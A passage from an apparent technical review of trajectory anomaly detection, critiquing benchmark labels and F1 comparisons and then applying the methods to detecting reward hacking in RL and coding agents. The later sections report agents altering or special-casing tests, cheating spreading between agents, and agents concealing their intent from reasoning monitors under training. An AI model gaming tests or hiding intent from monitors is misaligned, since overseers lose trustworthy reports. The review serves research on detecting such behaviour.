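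The label for the perturbed anomalies is wrong in all three datasets. Suppose a normal corridor robot, which commands left 5% of the time, starts choosing its command at random on 40% of its steps. It then commands left 23% of the time (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50%), and its expected policy surprise rises from 0.20 to 0.73 per step. The transition surprise stays at 0.33 because the floor responds to each command as before.

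Adding noise to the recorded states simulates a fault in a sensor that only the observer uses. The LunarLander agent chose its thruster commands based on the craft's true position, and Wang and colleagues added the noise to the recording afterwards. If a gust of wind had moved the craft, the agent would have seen the new position and reacted to it. None of the six tests changes how the environment responds to actions, so the claim that OIL-AD detects unexpected dynamics is largely untested.

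Nasvytis and colleagues built two groups of simulated tests for DEXTER. In the first, the simulator calculates the next state as usual and then adds noise to what the agent observes. In the second, it adds noise to the current state before calculating the next one, which changes where the agent actually goes. In both groups, the agent acts on what it observes, so the recording also includes its reactions to the noise.

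Route switches can also be mislabelled. Wang and colleagues tested IHiD on switches that join halves of two normal trajectories, but a taxi may follow such a route simply because its passenger wants to make that trip. For Chengdu, the paper gives the minimum distance between the joined points as 0.03 km. If the unit is correct, two taxis 30 m apart on the same wide road could qualify, and the "anomaly" would be an ordinary trip. The intended unit may have been degrees, which would make the minimum about 3 km. *CroTad* (2025) also joins two trajectories, but it limits the distance between consecutive points and labels only the second part as anomalous.

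Testers can label anomalies with rules instead of manufacturing them, but the labels then depend on the chosen thresholds. Bastola and colleagues labelled a simulated drive as containing a sudden turn if its sideways acceleration exceeded 0.8 m/s², the level at which 20% of people reported discomfort in an earlier study. Rules like this classed about 44% of their test drives as anomalous, so they are closer to defining imperfect driving than rare misbehaviour.

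Researchers have found similar flaws in general time-series benchmarks. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) lists mislabelled data, trivial anomalies and unrealistic proportions of anomalies among the problems with six commonly used datasets. *PaAno* (2026) adds that some points labelled as anomalies are indistinguishable from normal ones. Testers who create the anomalies themselves know which trajectories were altered, but the alterations can still be trivial to detect or too slight to matter.

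### OIL-AD's scores and the flag-everything baseline

The simplest possible detector flags every trajectory. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the base rate p, so its F1 score is

2p / (1 + p).

No strategy that ignores the data does better on average than flagging every trajectory. Flagging a random share q of trajectories gives an F1 of about 2pq / (p + q), where p is the share that are anomalous, and this is highest when q is 1. The table compares this baseline with OIL-AD and the best of the seven other methods that Wang and colleagues tested (F1 in per cent).

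| Dataset | Anomaly | Base rate | Flag everything | Best other method | OIL-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Policy | 5% | 9.5 | LSTM autoencoder, 96.4 | 99.8 |
| LunarLander | Perturbed | 5% | 9.5 | LSTM autoencoder, 96.6 | 98.0 |
| Chengdu | Policy | 14.3% | 25.0 | GM-VSAE, 65.2 | 80.4 |
| Chengdu | Perturbed | 14.3% | 25.0 | Local outlier factor, 45.6 | 80.4 |
| AIS | Policy | 9.1% | 16.7 | LSTM autoencoder, 31.3 | 39.6 |
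| AIS | Perturbed | 9.1% | 16.7 | GM-VSAE, 23.7 | 45.5 |

OIL-AD scores far above the baseline in every test. On LunarLander, the LSTM autoencoder does almost as well, so that dataset hardly distinguishes between capable detectors. OIL-AD's strongest result is for random actions in Chengdu, where it leads by 34.8 points. On the ship data, its scores are more than twice the baseline's, but about 70% of its alarms are false.

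On ship tracks, several of the other methods scored barely higher than flagging every track would, so outperforming them shows very little. On detours, the one-class SVM scored 18.8, GM-VSAE scored 17.5, and TS2vec, a neural network that learns general-purpose representations of time series, scored 16.5. On noisy tracks, local outlier factor and ECOD both scored about 15.

A detector can be useful even if it scores below the baseline. One that caught 10% of anomalies and never raised a false alarm would have an F1 of 18.2, well below the Chengdu baseline of 25.0, but most operators would prefer it to one that flags everything. A respectable F1 can also be misleading. In 12 of the 24 sensor-noise settings that Bastola and colleagues tested, the one-class SVM had an F1 of 0.611, exactly what flagging every drive would give, and a Matthews correlation of 0.

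The base rate also distorts comparisons between datasets. In *Anomaly Detection*, Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) trained a detector once and then added more and more anomalies to the test set. Its F1 rose although the detector had not changed. They point out that researchers can raise their scores by moving anomalies left over from the training split into the test set, and they conclude that researchers cannot use F1 to tell which dataset is harder. If 14.3% of the ship voyages above had been anomalous, as in Chengdu, OIL-AD's error rates would have produced an F1 of about 49 on detours instead of 39.6, closing roughly a quarter of the gap between ships and taxis.

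### Why rankings change between papers

Wang and colleagues tested OIL-AD again in 2025, this time as a competitor to IHiD. These are the F1 scores on large detours in the two papers.

| Method | Chengdu, OIL-AD paper | Chengdu, IHiD paper | Ships, OIL-AD paper | Ships, IHiD paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OIL-AD | 80.4 | 67.7 | 39.6 | 71.9 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 62.8 | 78.2 | 31.3 | 70.6 |
| GM-VSAE | 65.2 | 80.1 | 17.5 | 44.3 |
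| IHiD | – | 95.8 | – | 91.1 |

On Chengdu detours, OIL-AD scored 17.6 points higher than the LSTM autoencoder in the first paper and 10.5 points lower in the second. A different base rate cannot explain the reversal on its own, because in the first paper OIL-AD caught more of the detours and flagged fewer normal trips, so it would have scored higher at any base rate.

The later paper keeps only trips of more than 6 km and describes each point by latitude and longitude, whereas OIL-AD originally used grid cells. These changes may have suited the autoencoder better, since its recall rose from 75% to 100%. The size of the Chengdu detours probably mattered less. The detours added 20 grid cells in the first paper and 0.04 in the second, and both come to roughly 4 km if the second figure is in degrees and the cells are about 200 m wide.

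At sea, the added distance fell from 2 degrees to 1, which should make detours harder to detect, but all three methods improved. Sorting the voyages by destination port may have helped. The base rate may also have risen, but the IHiD paper does not report it. The isolation forest caught 48.8% of route switches at sea with a precision of 16.4%, which means the base rate in that test was at most 29%, the level at which the forest would have flagged every normal voyage. If the detour tests also had a 29% base rate, OIL-AD's original error rates would give an F1 of about 63, so a higher base rate could account for most of its apparent improvement.

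Another possible cause is that Wang and colleagues tuned every method for the best F1 in both papers. This tuning requires labelled anomalies. It can also favour methods with more settings, which have more ways to fit the test, and the researchers' own method, which they know best how to adjust. The newest method ranked first in both papers. *PaAno* lists threshold tuning among the practices that inflate scores and make comparisons unfair.

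Reporting the best of several attempts has a similar effect, and *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) measured how large it can be. Lyu scored the points of 250 time series with meaningless values, such as random numbers, and counted how often these scores reached at least 90% of the best result from six real detectors. With AUROC as the measure, a single attempt succeeded on 4% of the series, but the best of 41 attempts succeeded on 60%. With the area under the precision-recall curve, the figures were 2% and 8%. Anomalies made up only about 0.3% of the points in a typical series, so a random detector's precision stayed near that level over repeated attempts.

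Kim and colleagues provide some independent evidence for OIL-AD. They ran it 20 times on voyages from the same strait and the same six months as the original paper. It detected 78% of their detours with a precision of 40%, and its average F1 was 0.524, compared with 0.396 in the original paper. The published rates imply that about 9% of the voyages were anomalous, as in the original paper, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But they chose the alarm threshold on a separate set of voyages containing the same kind of detour. Although this avoids tuning on the test set, it still gives the observer labelled examples of the anomaly to be detected.

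F1 had a standard deviation of 0.06 across these runs. Wang and colleagues averaged five repeats but did not report the spread, so it is hard to know how much chance contributed to leads such as OIL-AD's 8.3 points over the LSTM autoencoder in the maritime test.

### When anomalies are rare

Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of anomalies than an operator would see in practice. In a test on Chengdu trips, 14.3% of which were detours, OIL-AD had a recall of 84% and a precision of 77.2%. At these rates, 1,000 trips would include 143 detours, of which OIL-AD would catch about 120. It would also flag about 35 of the 857 normal trips, a false-alarm rate of 4.1%.

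Now suppose that only one trip in 1,000 is a detour. Among 100,000 trips, the same detector catches 84 of the 100 detours but also flags about 4,100 normal trips, so only 2% of its alarms are correct.

| Base rate | Precision | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 89 | 67 |
| 14.3% | 77% | 80 | 25 |
| 1% | 17% | 28 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4 | 0.2 |

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.084%, about a fiftieth of its present level, for half of the alarms to be correct at a base rate of one in 1,000. The problem is worse for ships, because OIL-AD flagged about 16% of normal voyages in the detour test. If one voyage in 1,000 were a detour, only about one alarm in 250 would be correct.

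Whether this is acceptable depends on how much work or disruption each alarm causes. Reviewing 50 recordings to find one fraudulent trip may be worthwhile if each takes a minute, but stopping 50 taxis to find it would not be.

An operator can do much better if the same agents misbehave repeatedly. Suppose one driver in 1,000 takes a detour on every trip, and the operator investigates anybody with at least five alarms in ten trips. The operator would almost certainly investigate a dishonest driver. If false alarms were independent from trip to trip, an honest driver would have about a 26 in a million chance of being investigated, and about 97% of the drivers under investigation would be dishonest. The alarms would not actually be independent, because a driver with an unusual but legitimate job would keep setting off the detector. Still, judging drivers by several trips could remove much of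 the base-rate problem, but an operator cannot combine evidence this way when a robot commits a single dangerous act.

### A sounder test

A simulator lets a tester change an agent's goal and its environment separately. For LunarLander, the tester could train one agent to land at a different site and record it under normal conditions, then record both the normal agent and the agent with the new goal with a weakened engine. A detector meant to find both anomalous intentions and unexpected dynamics should flag all three cases, and one meant to identify the cause should tell them apart. The test also needs normal agents in rare but legitimate conditions, such as a crowded day for the corridor robot, where the detector should raise no alarm.

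The final test should include types of anomaly that were not used to design the detector. A researcher who has only normal demonstrations may reasonably invent a few detours to check that the software works, but a good score on similar detours is weak evidence that the detector will catch other misbehaviour. One solution is to have someone else design the test. For *Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection*, an independent red team inserted anomalies into simulated journeys and kept its rules secret from the people building the model. Bastola and colleagues tried a weaker version, removing two or three of the five groups of anomalous driving from the training drives. TRAP's F1 then ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 depending on which groups were missing, and an isolation forest beat it in one of the four cases.

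The tester should set the alarm threshold from held-out normal trajectories, for example with a conformal method, and then measure the false-alarm rate on fresh ones. The detector's own settings don't predict that rate well. OIL-AD's isolation forest left 0.8% of normal training windows outside its boundary for Chengdu and 4.5% for the ships. Judging from its results, however, it raised false alarms on about 4% of normal Chengdu trips and 16% of normal ship trips, probably in part because each trip contains many windows.

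To measure detection delay, the tester has to know when each anomaly begins. If a test has only one label per trajectory, an alarm that sounds before a taxi has left its route counts as a success. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) labels every time step. To create a route deviation, it alters a ship's speed and heading so that the error grows over the first two-thirds of a window, then returns the ship smoothly to its route. The deviation has a clear starting time and no sudden jumps that would be trivial to detect.

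Nasvytis and colleagues start each anomaly at a random moment, so a detector cannot succeed by raising an alarm at a fixed time. However, they count a missed anomaly as a delay equal to the maximum run length. With a limit of 200 steps, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies after 10 steps and misses the rest has an average delay of 29 steps, which describes neither group. Reporting the share of anomalies detected separately from the delay among those detected is clearer.

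Any new detector should also be compared with a trivial rule. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025) presents one that counts how many of a case's features fall below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. On a popular collection of benchmark datasets, the rule ranked second of five methods, ahead of two based on neural networks, though its differences from the others were not statistically significant. However, it cannot detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because each of the anomaly's coordinates falls between those percentiles.

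A trivial rule for detecting detours is to flag trips that are unusually long for their origin and destination. A detour that adds 20 cells in a grid 50 cells wide should stand out. Neither the OIL-AD paper nor the IHiD paper includes this rule among its baselines, so it is unknown how much of the methods' success on large detours requires a model of the agent's decisions. The rule needs the whole trip, but a version that compares the distance travelled so far with the progress made could work during the trip.

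Critics disagree about which measure to report. Fourure and colleagues recommend AUROC because it does not depend on the base rate, while Lyu prefers measures based on precision because they are harder to inflate by repeated attempts. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) finds that the field still has no universally accepted standard. For whole trajectories, the most useful measures are recall for each type of anomaly and the false-alarm rate, both at a threshold fixed in advance. A reader can then calculate precision for any base rate, so the test set does not need a realistic proportion of anomalies.

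The test set needs to be large enough. Röchner and colleagues warn that random subsets of data with few anomalies can miss whole types of anomaly, and they recommend reporting confidence intervals. If a detector catches 84 of 100 detours, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 90%. Low false-alarm rates take far more data to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the 0.084% needed for rare detours, a tester would have to run about 3,600 independent normal trips without a false alarm.

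## Applying the approach to AI agents that exploit their reward

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high training reward without achieving what the designer wanted. Suppose the designer wants the corridor robot to reach the right-hand end, but gives it a reward of 1 each time it crosses a sensor halfway along. A crossing indicates progress if the robot drives straight through. But a robot that has learned to maximise its reward moves back and forth over the sensor and never reaches the end, so its trajectory looks much like that of the patrolling robot.

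Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that nobody can observe the true objective directly, so designers train on a proxy reward that approximates it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define proxies and reward hacking more exactly, relative to a base policy such as typical human driving. A reward is a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

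Detecting reward hacking closely resembles the observer's problem. Normal agents behave as the designer intended, the reward hacker's behaviour serves a different end, and the observer cannot see the true reward. Checking for a drop in reward doesn't help, because a reward hacker's training reward goes up. However, both kinds of agent may have trained on the same proxy reward and differ only in how well they exploit it. In that case, "anomalous intention" describes the goal the behaviour appears to serve rather than the reward the agent received, and behaviour alone cannot fully separate goals from competence.

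### The Polynomaly benchmark

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, framed detecting reward hacking as an anomaly-detection task. They first trained agents in four simulations with nine flawed rewards. In one simulation, the agent controls a car joining a highway among human-driven cars. The designer wants short commutes, but the reward is average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, while those with large networks stopped on the on-ramp, which kept the highway moving quickly but left their passengers stuck.

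In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as networks grew. In four of these, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, so trends in smaller networks were of little use for predicting the change. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a benchmark called Polynomaly, in which a detector receives a trusted policy and must decide whether an unknown policy is acceptable or problematic. The trusted policy is a small or medium-sized network that people have checked. One of the researchers labelled the unknown policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones. Leaving these out probably makes the task easier.

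The baseline detectors run the unknown policy and compare its action probabilities P with the probabilities Q that the trusted policy gives in the same state. One comparison is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P(a) ln(P(a) / M(a)) over all actions a. It is 0 for identical probabilities and at most ln 2, or 0.69. If the trusted robot commands right with probability 0.95 and the unknown one does so with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.14. The Hellinger distance is a similar measure. The detectors summarise each run by the average distance or by the range, which is the difference between the largest and smallest distances.

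The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merging, only part of the road measured | 16 | 9 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 23 | 7 | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
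| COVID response, political cost ignored | 13 | 6 | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

No detector did well on every task. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence tied for best on the bottleneck task but did slightly worse than chance on the COVID task, where the range of the Hellinger distance worked best. In that simulation, large networks imposed restrictions much earlier than small ones. If the networks disagreed on only a few days, an average could dilute the disagreement, while the range would preserve it.

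These comparisons rest on very few policies. The bottleneck task has nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which make 27 pairs, so an AUROC of 88.9% means the detector ranked 24 pairs correctly. Problematic policies are also common, so flagging every policy can give a high F1. On the first merging task it would give 0.824, which was also the best F1 that each of the three detectors reached.

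Polynomaly's detectors use more information than a passive observer has. They need the unknown agent's full action probabilities, but a recording shows only the action it chose. They also need to run the trusted policy in the states the unknown agent reaches. An observer could instead clone a policy from recordings of normal agents and measure how unlikely each of the unknown agent's recorded actions is under it, but a cloned policy is unreliable in states that normal agents avoid. Even the original trusted policy may be a poor guide in those states, because people approved it based on its behavior in ordinary conditions.

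*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) comes closer to testing detection from normal examples alone. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes from Atari games, simulated robots and other tasks, and classed 21.3% as reward hacking. An LSTM autoencoder intended to learn only from normal episodes had an F1 of 0.696, an isolation forest 0.672 and a one-class SVM 0.653. Flagging every episode would give 0.351, so all three methods found real differences between reward hacking and normal episodes.

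The comparison has two weaknesses. The autoencoder's input includes the training reward, which our observer cannot see. The paper also describes all 2,156 labelled episodes as non-hacking when explaining the autoencoder's training, so it is unclear whether the training set included hacking episodes. Shihab and colleagues' combination of detectors reached 0.800, but some of those detectors compare the training reward with the true objective.

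### Comparing where agents go

Small differences in an agent's choices can lead to large differences in where it spends its time. Suppose cleaning robots in a corridor of 20 cells normally command left and right equally often. Over a long run on a good floor, they spend 5% of their time in each cell. One robot then gets credit for extra cleaning at the left-hand end because of a faulty dirt sensor, and it learns to command left 60% of the time. It now spends 87% of its time in the five leftmost cells, where normal robots spend 25%.

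The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two robots' commands is 0.005 in every cell. The divergence between their distributions over the cells is 0.27, more than 50 times as large. An observer with a long recording could still detect the shift from the commands, since 600 left commands in 1,000 are more than six standard deviations above the normal average. But acceptable robots might differ from one another by as much, and the observer can't tell from the commands alone how much the difference affects the cleaning.

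An occupancy measure describes where a policy goes and what it does there. For a policy π, it is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of γᵗ over the times t when the agent is in state s and takes action a.

The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. As γ approaches 1, the measure approaches the share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair. The measure can also be defined over states alone.

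Laidlaw and colleagues use occupancy measures to discourage reward hacking during training. They subtract a penalty from the proxy reward, and the penalty grows as the agent's occupancy measure moves away from the base policy's. One way they measure this distance is the χ² divergence, the average of μ(s, a) / μ_base(s, a) − 1 over the state-action pairs the agent visits. It grows quickly when an agent spends time on pairs that the base policy rarely visits. For the cleaning robot, the χ² divergence is 0.04 between commands and 3.0 between positions.

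They prove that if the proxy's correlation with the true reward is r under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

Each gain is an improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The bound requires the agent to visit only pairs that the base policy sometimes visits. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.4. If χ² is 0.25, the true gain is at least 0.125. If χ² is 1, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward could fall despite the same proxy gain. Our observer cannot calculate the bound because r depends on the true reward. But the result explains why unfamiliar states are a warning sign, because the proxy has a known relationship with the true reward only where the base policy has been.

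Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on action differences cannot provide such a guarantee. For a very broad class of these penalties, there is an environment in which a policy improves the penalised reward while earning less true reward than the base policy. In their glucose simulation, for example, an agent doses insulin for a patient with diabetes, and its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy but left the patient's typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

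The table shows the true reward (higher is better) after training with χ² penalties. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. In the last task, a robot waters tomatoes but earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
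| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| Penalty on state-action pairs | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

The penalty on state-action pairs beat the penalty on actions in all four tasks. Penalizing states alone was better in three but worse in traffic, so an observer should use the actions as well. These results are for training, not for detection. They also use the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, and a designer could not identify that strength without measuring the true reward.

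The method does suit a passive observer in one respect. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a network to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the base policy's, and an observer could train the same kind of network on recordings. However, the observer would need many recordings of the suspect agent. The method would not identify the cause of a departure from the base policy, because a slippery floor also changes where a robot spends its time. An occupancy measure also omits the order of events.

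### Recordings of language-model agents

A language-model agent's trajectory consists of messages, commands and command outputs. The state includes the conversation so far and the contents of any files the agent can change. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that comparing actions and comparing occupancy measures are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, because the whole response is one action. The two comparisons can differ for agents that use tools over many steps.

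The same conversation almost never occurs twice, so an observer cannot count visits to states and must first represent each step numerically. In *Trajectory Guard*, standard detectors failed when they averaged these representations. *Trajectory Guard* also compared the whole trajectory with the user's task, and training on matching pairs of tasks and trajectories raised F1 to about 0.82. However, the resulting model ignored the order of the steps and did not transfer well between recording formats.

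*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) is closer to one-class detection. It trains a model on successful runs to learn how an agent's internal representations normally change from step to step. The method then looks for steps in a failed run that depart from this pattern. It needs access to the agent's internals and is designed to explain failures already noticed, whereas a reward hacker may pass every visible check and go unnoticed.

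Most work on detecting reward hacking in coding agents instead uses a language model to read the trajectory. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a test with 517 synthetic trajectories, 249 of them benign. The hacks include altering tests, writing code that recognises particular test cases and extending a time limit instead of making a program faster. Software engineers reviewed the generated trajectories and rejected about 19% of them.

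The researchers showed each detector either one trajectory or a group of up to ten. GPT-5.2 scored 63% with groups and 45% with single trajectories on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hacks and benign trajectories. The paper calls this figure the detection rate, but it is not the share of hacks detected. Tossing a coin would score about 50% on the full dataset, so the single-trajectory result is very poor. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single trajectories but missed most of the hacks.

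A group of trajectories gives a detector something to compare each one with, much as normal demonstrations do. The detectors identified the type of hack more accurately when a larger share of the group was benign. But TRACE does not give the detector labels for the benign trajectories, so the detector has to infer what is normal from a mixed group. Hacks that depend on context were harder to identify. On average across group sizes, detectors recognised test manipulation fairly reliably but did much worse on leaked information and misuse of tools. They also tended to treat a hack as acceptable if the user had accepted the result.

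Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address a different problem in *TrajAD* because they train on labelled errors. They took about 31,700 good trajectories, introduced an error into a copy of each and trained a small language model on both versions. The errors were failed tasks, wasted steps and continuing when the agent should have stopped. Training raised the model's macro F1 from 70.4% to 81.8%. The trained model also identified the faulty step and its content in 53.8% of cases, while no untrained model exceeded 9.1%.

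TrajAD also reached a macro F1 of 83.1% on a type of task left out of its training, but the kinds of error were the same as in training. A coding agent that efficiently alters a test, reports success and stops might make none of these errors, so this result is little evidence of whether TrajAD can detect reward hacking.

### Later tests in 2026

TRACE's scores are for models available in January 2026, and several later studies test detection differently. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, which contains both naturally occurring and synthetic hacks in trajectories from agents doing machine-learning research. The detector has to identify the commands that carry out the hack, which gives an investigator more information than one label per trajectory.

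*HACKTRACE* (2026) provides 173,561 labelled coding trajectories and trains a detector on the agent's internal states. The labels mark attempted shortcuts whether or not they succeed, so the detector learns to recognise the behaviour rather than its effect on the score. Like TrajAD, the detector relies on examples of misbehaviour, which our observer does not have.

*BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model only the task, the trajectory and the reported outcome. The model missed 65% of the hacks, flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs and had an average accuracy of 36.4%. The paper concludes that the trajectory alone carries too little information for reliable detection. That conclusion is too strong, because a detector with no useful information should be right about half the time on a balanced sample. An accuracy well below that suggests that the model misread the evidence or that the sample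 was unusually misleading. But the paper is right that a transcript can omit important facts, such as whether an altered file affected the grade.

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, examines whether a detector can distinguish cheating from honest mistakes. This is hard for anomaly detection because both may look unusual. In a simulated office task, an agent must check a set of orders, and its visible score is the share it marks complete. It can cheat by marking unchecked orders complete or by removing difficult orders from the list. It can also get a misleadingly high score through an honest mistake, by checking an order incorrectly.

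The main comparison used 14 attempts to cheat and 29 honest failures in which the score exceeded the real progress. A small language model had an AUROC of 0.64, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, had an AUROC of 0.80 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.93). Gemini caught 9 of the 14 attempts and flagged 1 of the full set of 35 honest failures. Two simple rules written for the known exploits caught all 14, with the same single false alarm.

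Rules do not help with exploits that nobody anticipated. Kezendirane tested one in which the agent raises the share of orders completed by adding extra orders to the list and completing those. Gemini usually described the action correctly but flagged none of the first 5 cases and none of 25 new ones. The smaller model flagged all 25 new cases, but its explanations described actions that had not occurred.

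Learning from normal examples could be most useful here. If honest agents never add orders, a detector trained on their recordings could flag the action even if no one had identified it as a form of cheating. Kezendirane did not test such a detector, and it might also flag an honest agent that added an order for a good reason.

### Unusual but acceptable behaviour

An anomaly score measures how far an agent's behaviour is from the reference, not whether the difference is an improvement. In Pan and colleagues' version of the Atari game Riverraid, the proxy reward favours staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward is the game score. Larger networks shot less, steered more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points, so they did better on both rewards. Some other agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. A detector that used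 a small network as its reference might flag both groups.

The table of training penalties supports the same conclusion. In the glucose task, the best policy trained with a penalty on state-action pairs earned far more true reward than the base policy, and it had to behave differently to do so. An operator who rejected every departure from the base policy would lose such improvements, but widening the normal region to include them would also admit some reward hacks.

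Whether a departure is a hack can depend on what the designer values. The large networks in the COVID simulation kept both hospital use and average restrictions low by acting early. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true reward includes the political cost of imposing restrictions before the public sees much illness. A designer who gave that cost less weight might prefer this policy. An observer who does not know the true reward can report that the policy is unusual, but someone else must judge whether it is worse.

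More capable agents therefore need a reference that improves with them. The operator could have people review a sample of the new agent's unusual runs, or check its results with tests hidden from the agent, and then add the acceptable runs to the normal demonstrations. Without such checks, updating the reference could make reward hacking look normal.

### When cheating spreads

Agents that share their work can all change in the same direction. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing special code to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

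Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats also cheated.

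Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A detector that learns normal behaviour from such a population could learn to accept cheating. Contamination of 30% would be three times the highest level in the studies of contaminated training data. If almost all the agents in a team cheated, a detector that compared each agent with its teammates would flag the honest ones. Combining alarms from many agents would not help either, because the agents influence one another, so their behaviour is not independent evidence.

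Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second network problem. Warnings from honest agents also helped limit the spread, particularly before the system had accepted a cheat. In the networks, these warnings held the share of cheaters to 12% after three rounds.

An operator could reduce the risk by keeping a fixed set of normal demonstrations from before the agents began sharing work. These demonstrations may still include cheating. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's work. The operator should therefore check the demonstrations with hidden tests. Vaid also recommends using hidden tests before a system marks any work as accepted. Removing detected cheats from the shared record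 might limit copying, but Vaid leaves this for future research.

### Training against a detector

A detector can lose accuracy when developers use its score to train the agent. If they subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the anomaly score is high, the agent can avoid the penalty by behaving normally or by reward hacking in a way the detector misses. Training favours whichever earns more reward. The behaviours the detector misses become further flaws in the reward, so a low score is weaker evidence that the agent is behaving well.

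When Pan and colleagues proposed Polynomaly, they suggested using detectors to train unwanted behaviour away, and warned that such detectors would have to withstand an agent optimised against them. Vaid describes later evidence from coding agents whose developers added a monitor of the agents' written reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents continued to cheat but wrote reasoning that concealed their intention. Other researchers found that concealment can arise even when training penalises only the agent's final actions.

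A detector that reduces each trajectory to a few numbers may be especially vulnerable to agents trained against it, since many different behaviours produce the same numbers. Such training also makes earlier error rates unreliable, so a detector's success in catching 84% of anomalies beforehand does not predict how many it would catch afterwards. Selection can have a similar, probably weaker effect, because developers who train many agents and keep those with the lowest anomaly scores will keep some anomalous agents that the detector missed.

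Training against a measure of abnormality can still help. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties prevented the worst reward hacking in all four simulations above. As the agent changed, the researchers kept retraining the network that compared it with the base policy. This allows the comparison to reflect new behaviour but requires fresh recordings throughout training. Penalising differences in actions failed to improve on the base policy in two of the four tasks, so the choice of measure matters.

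Developers who want a reliable check should keep at least one detector out of training and selection, and test it on new examples of misbehaviour from the trained agent. If they keep adjusting the training until its alarms stop, they are optimising against that detector too.
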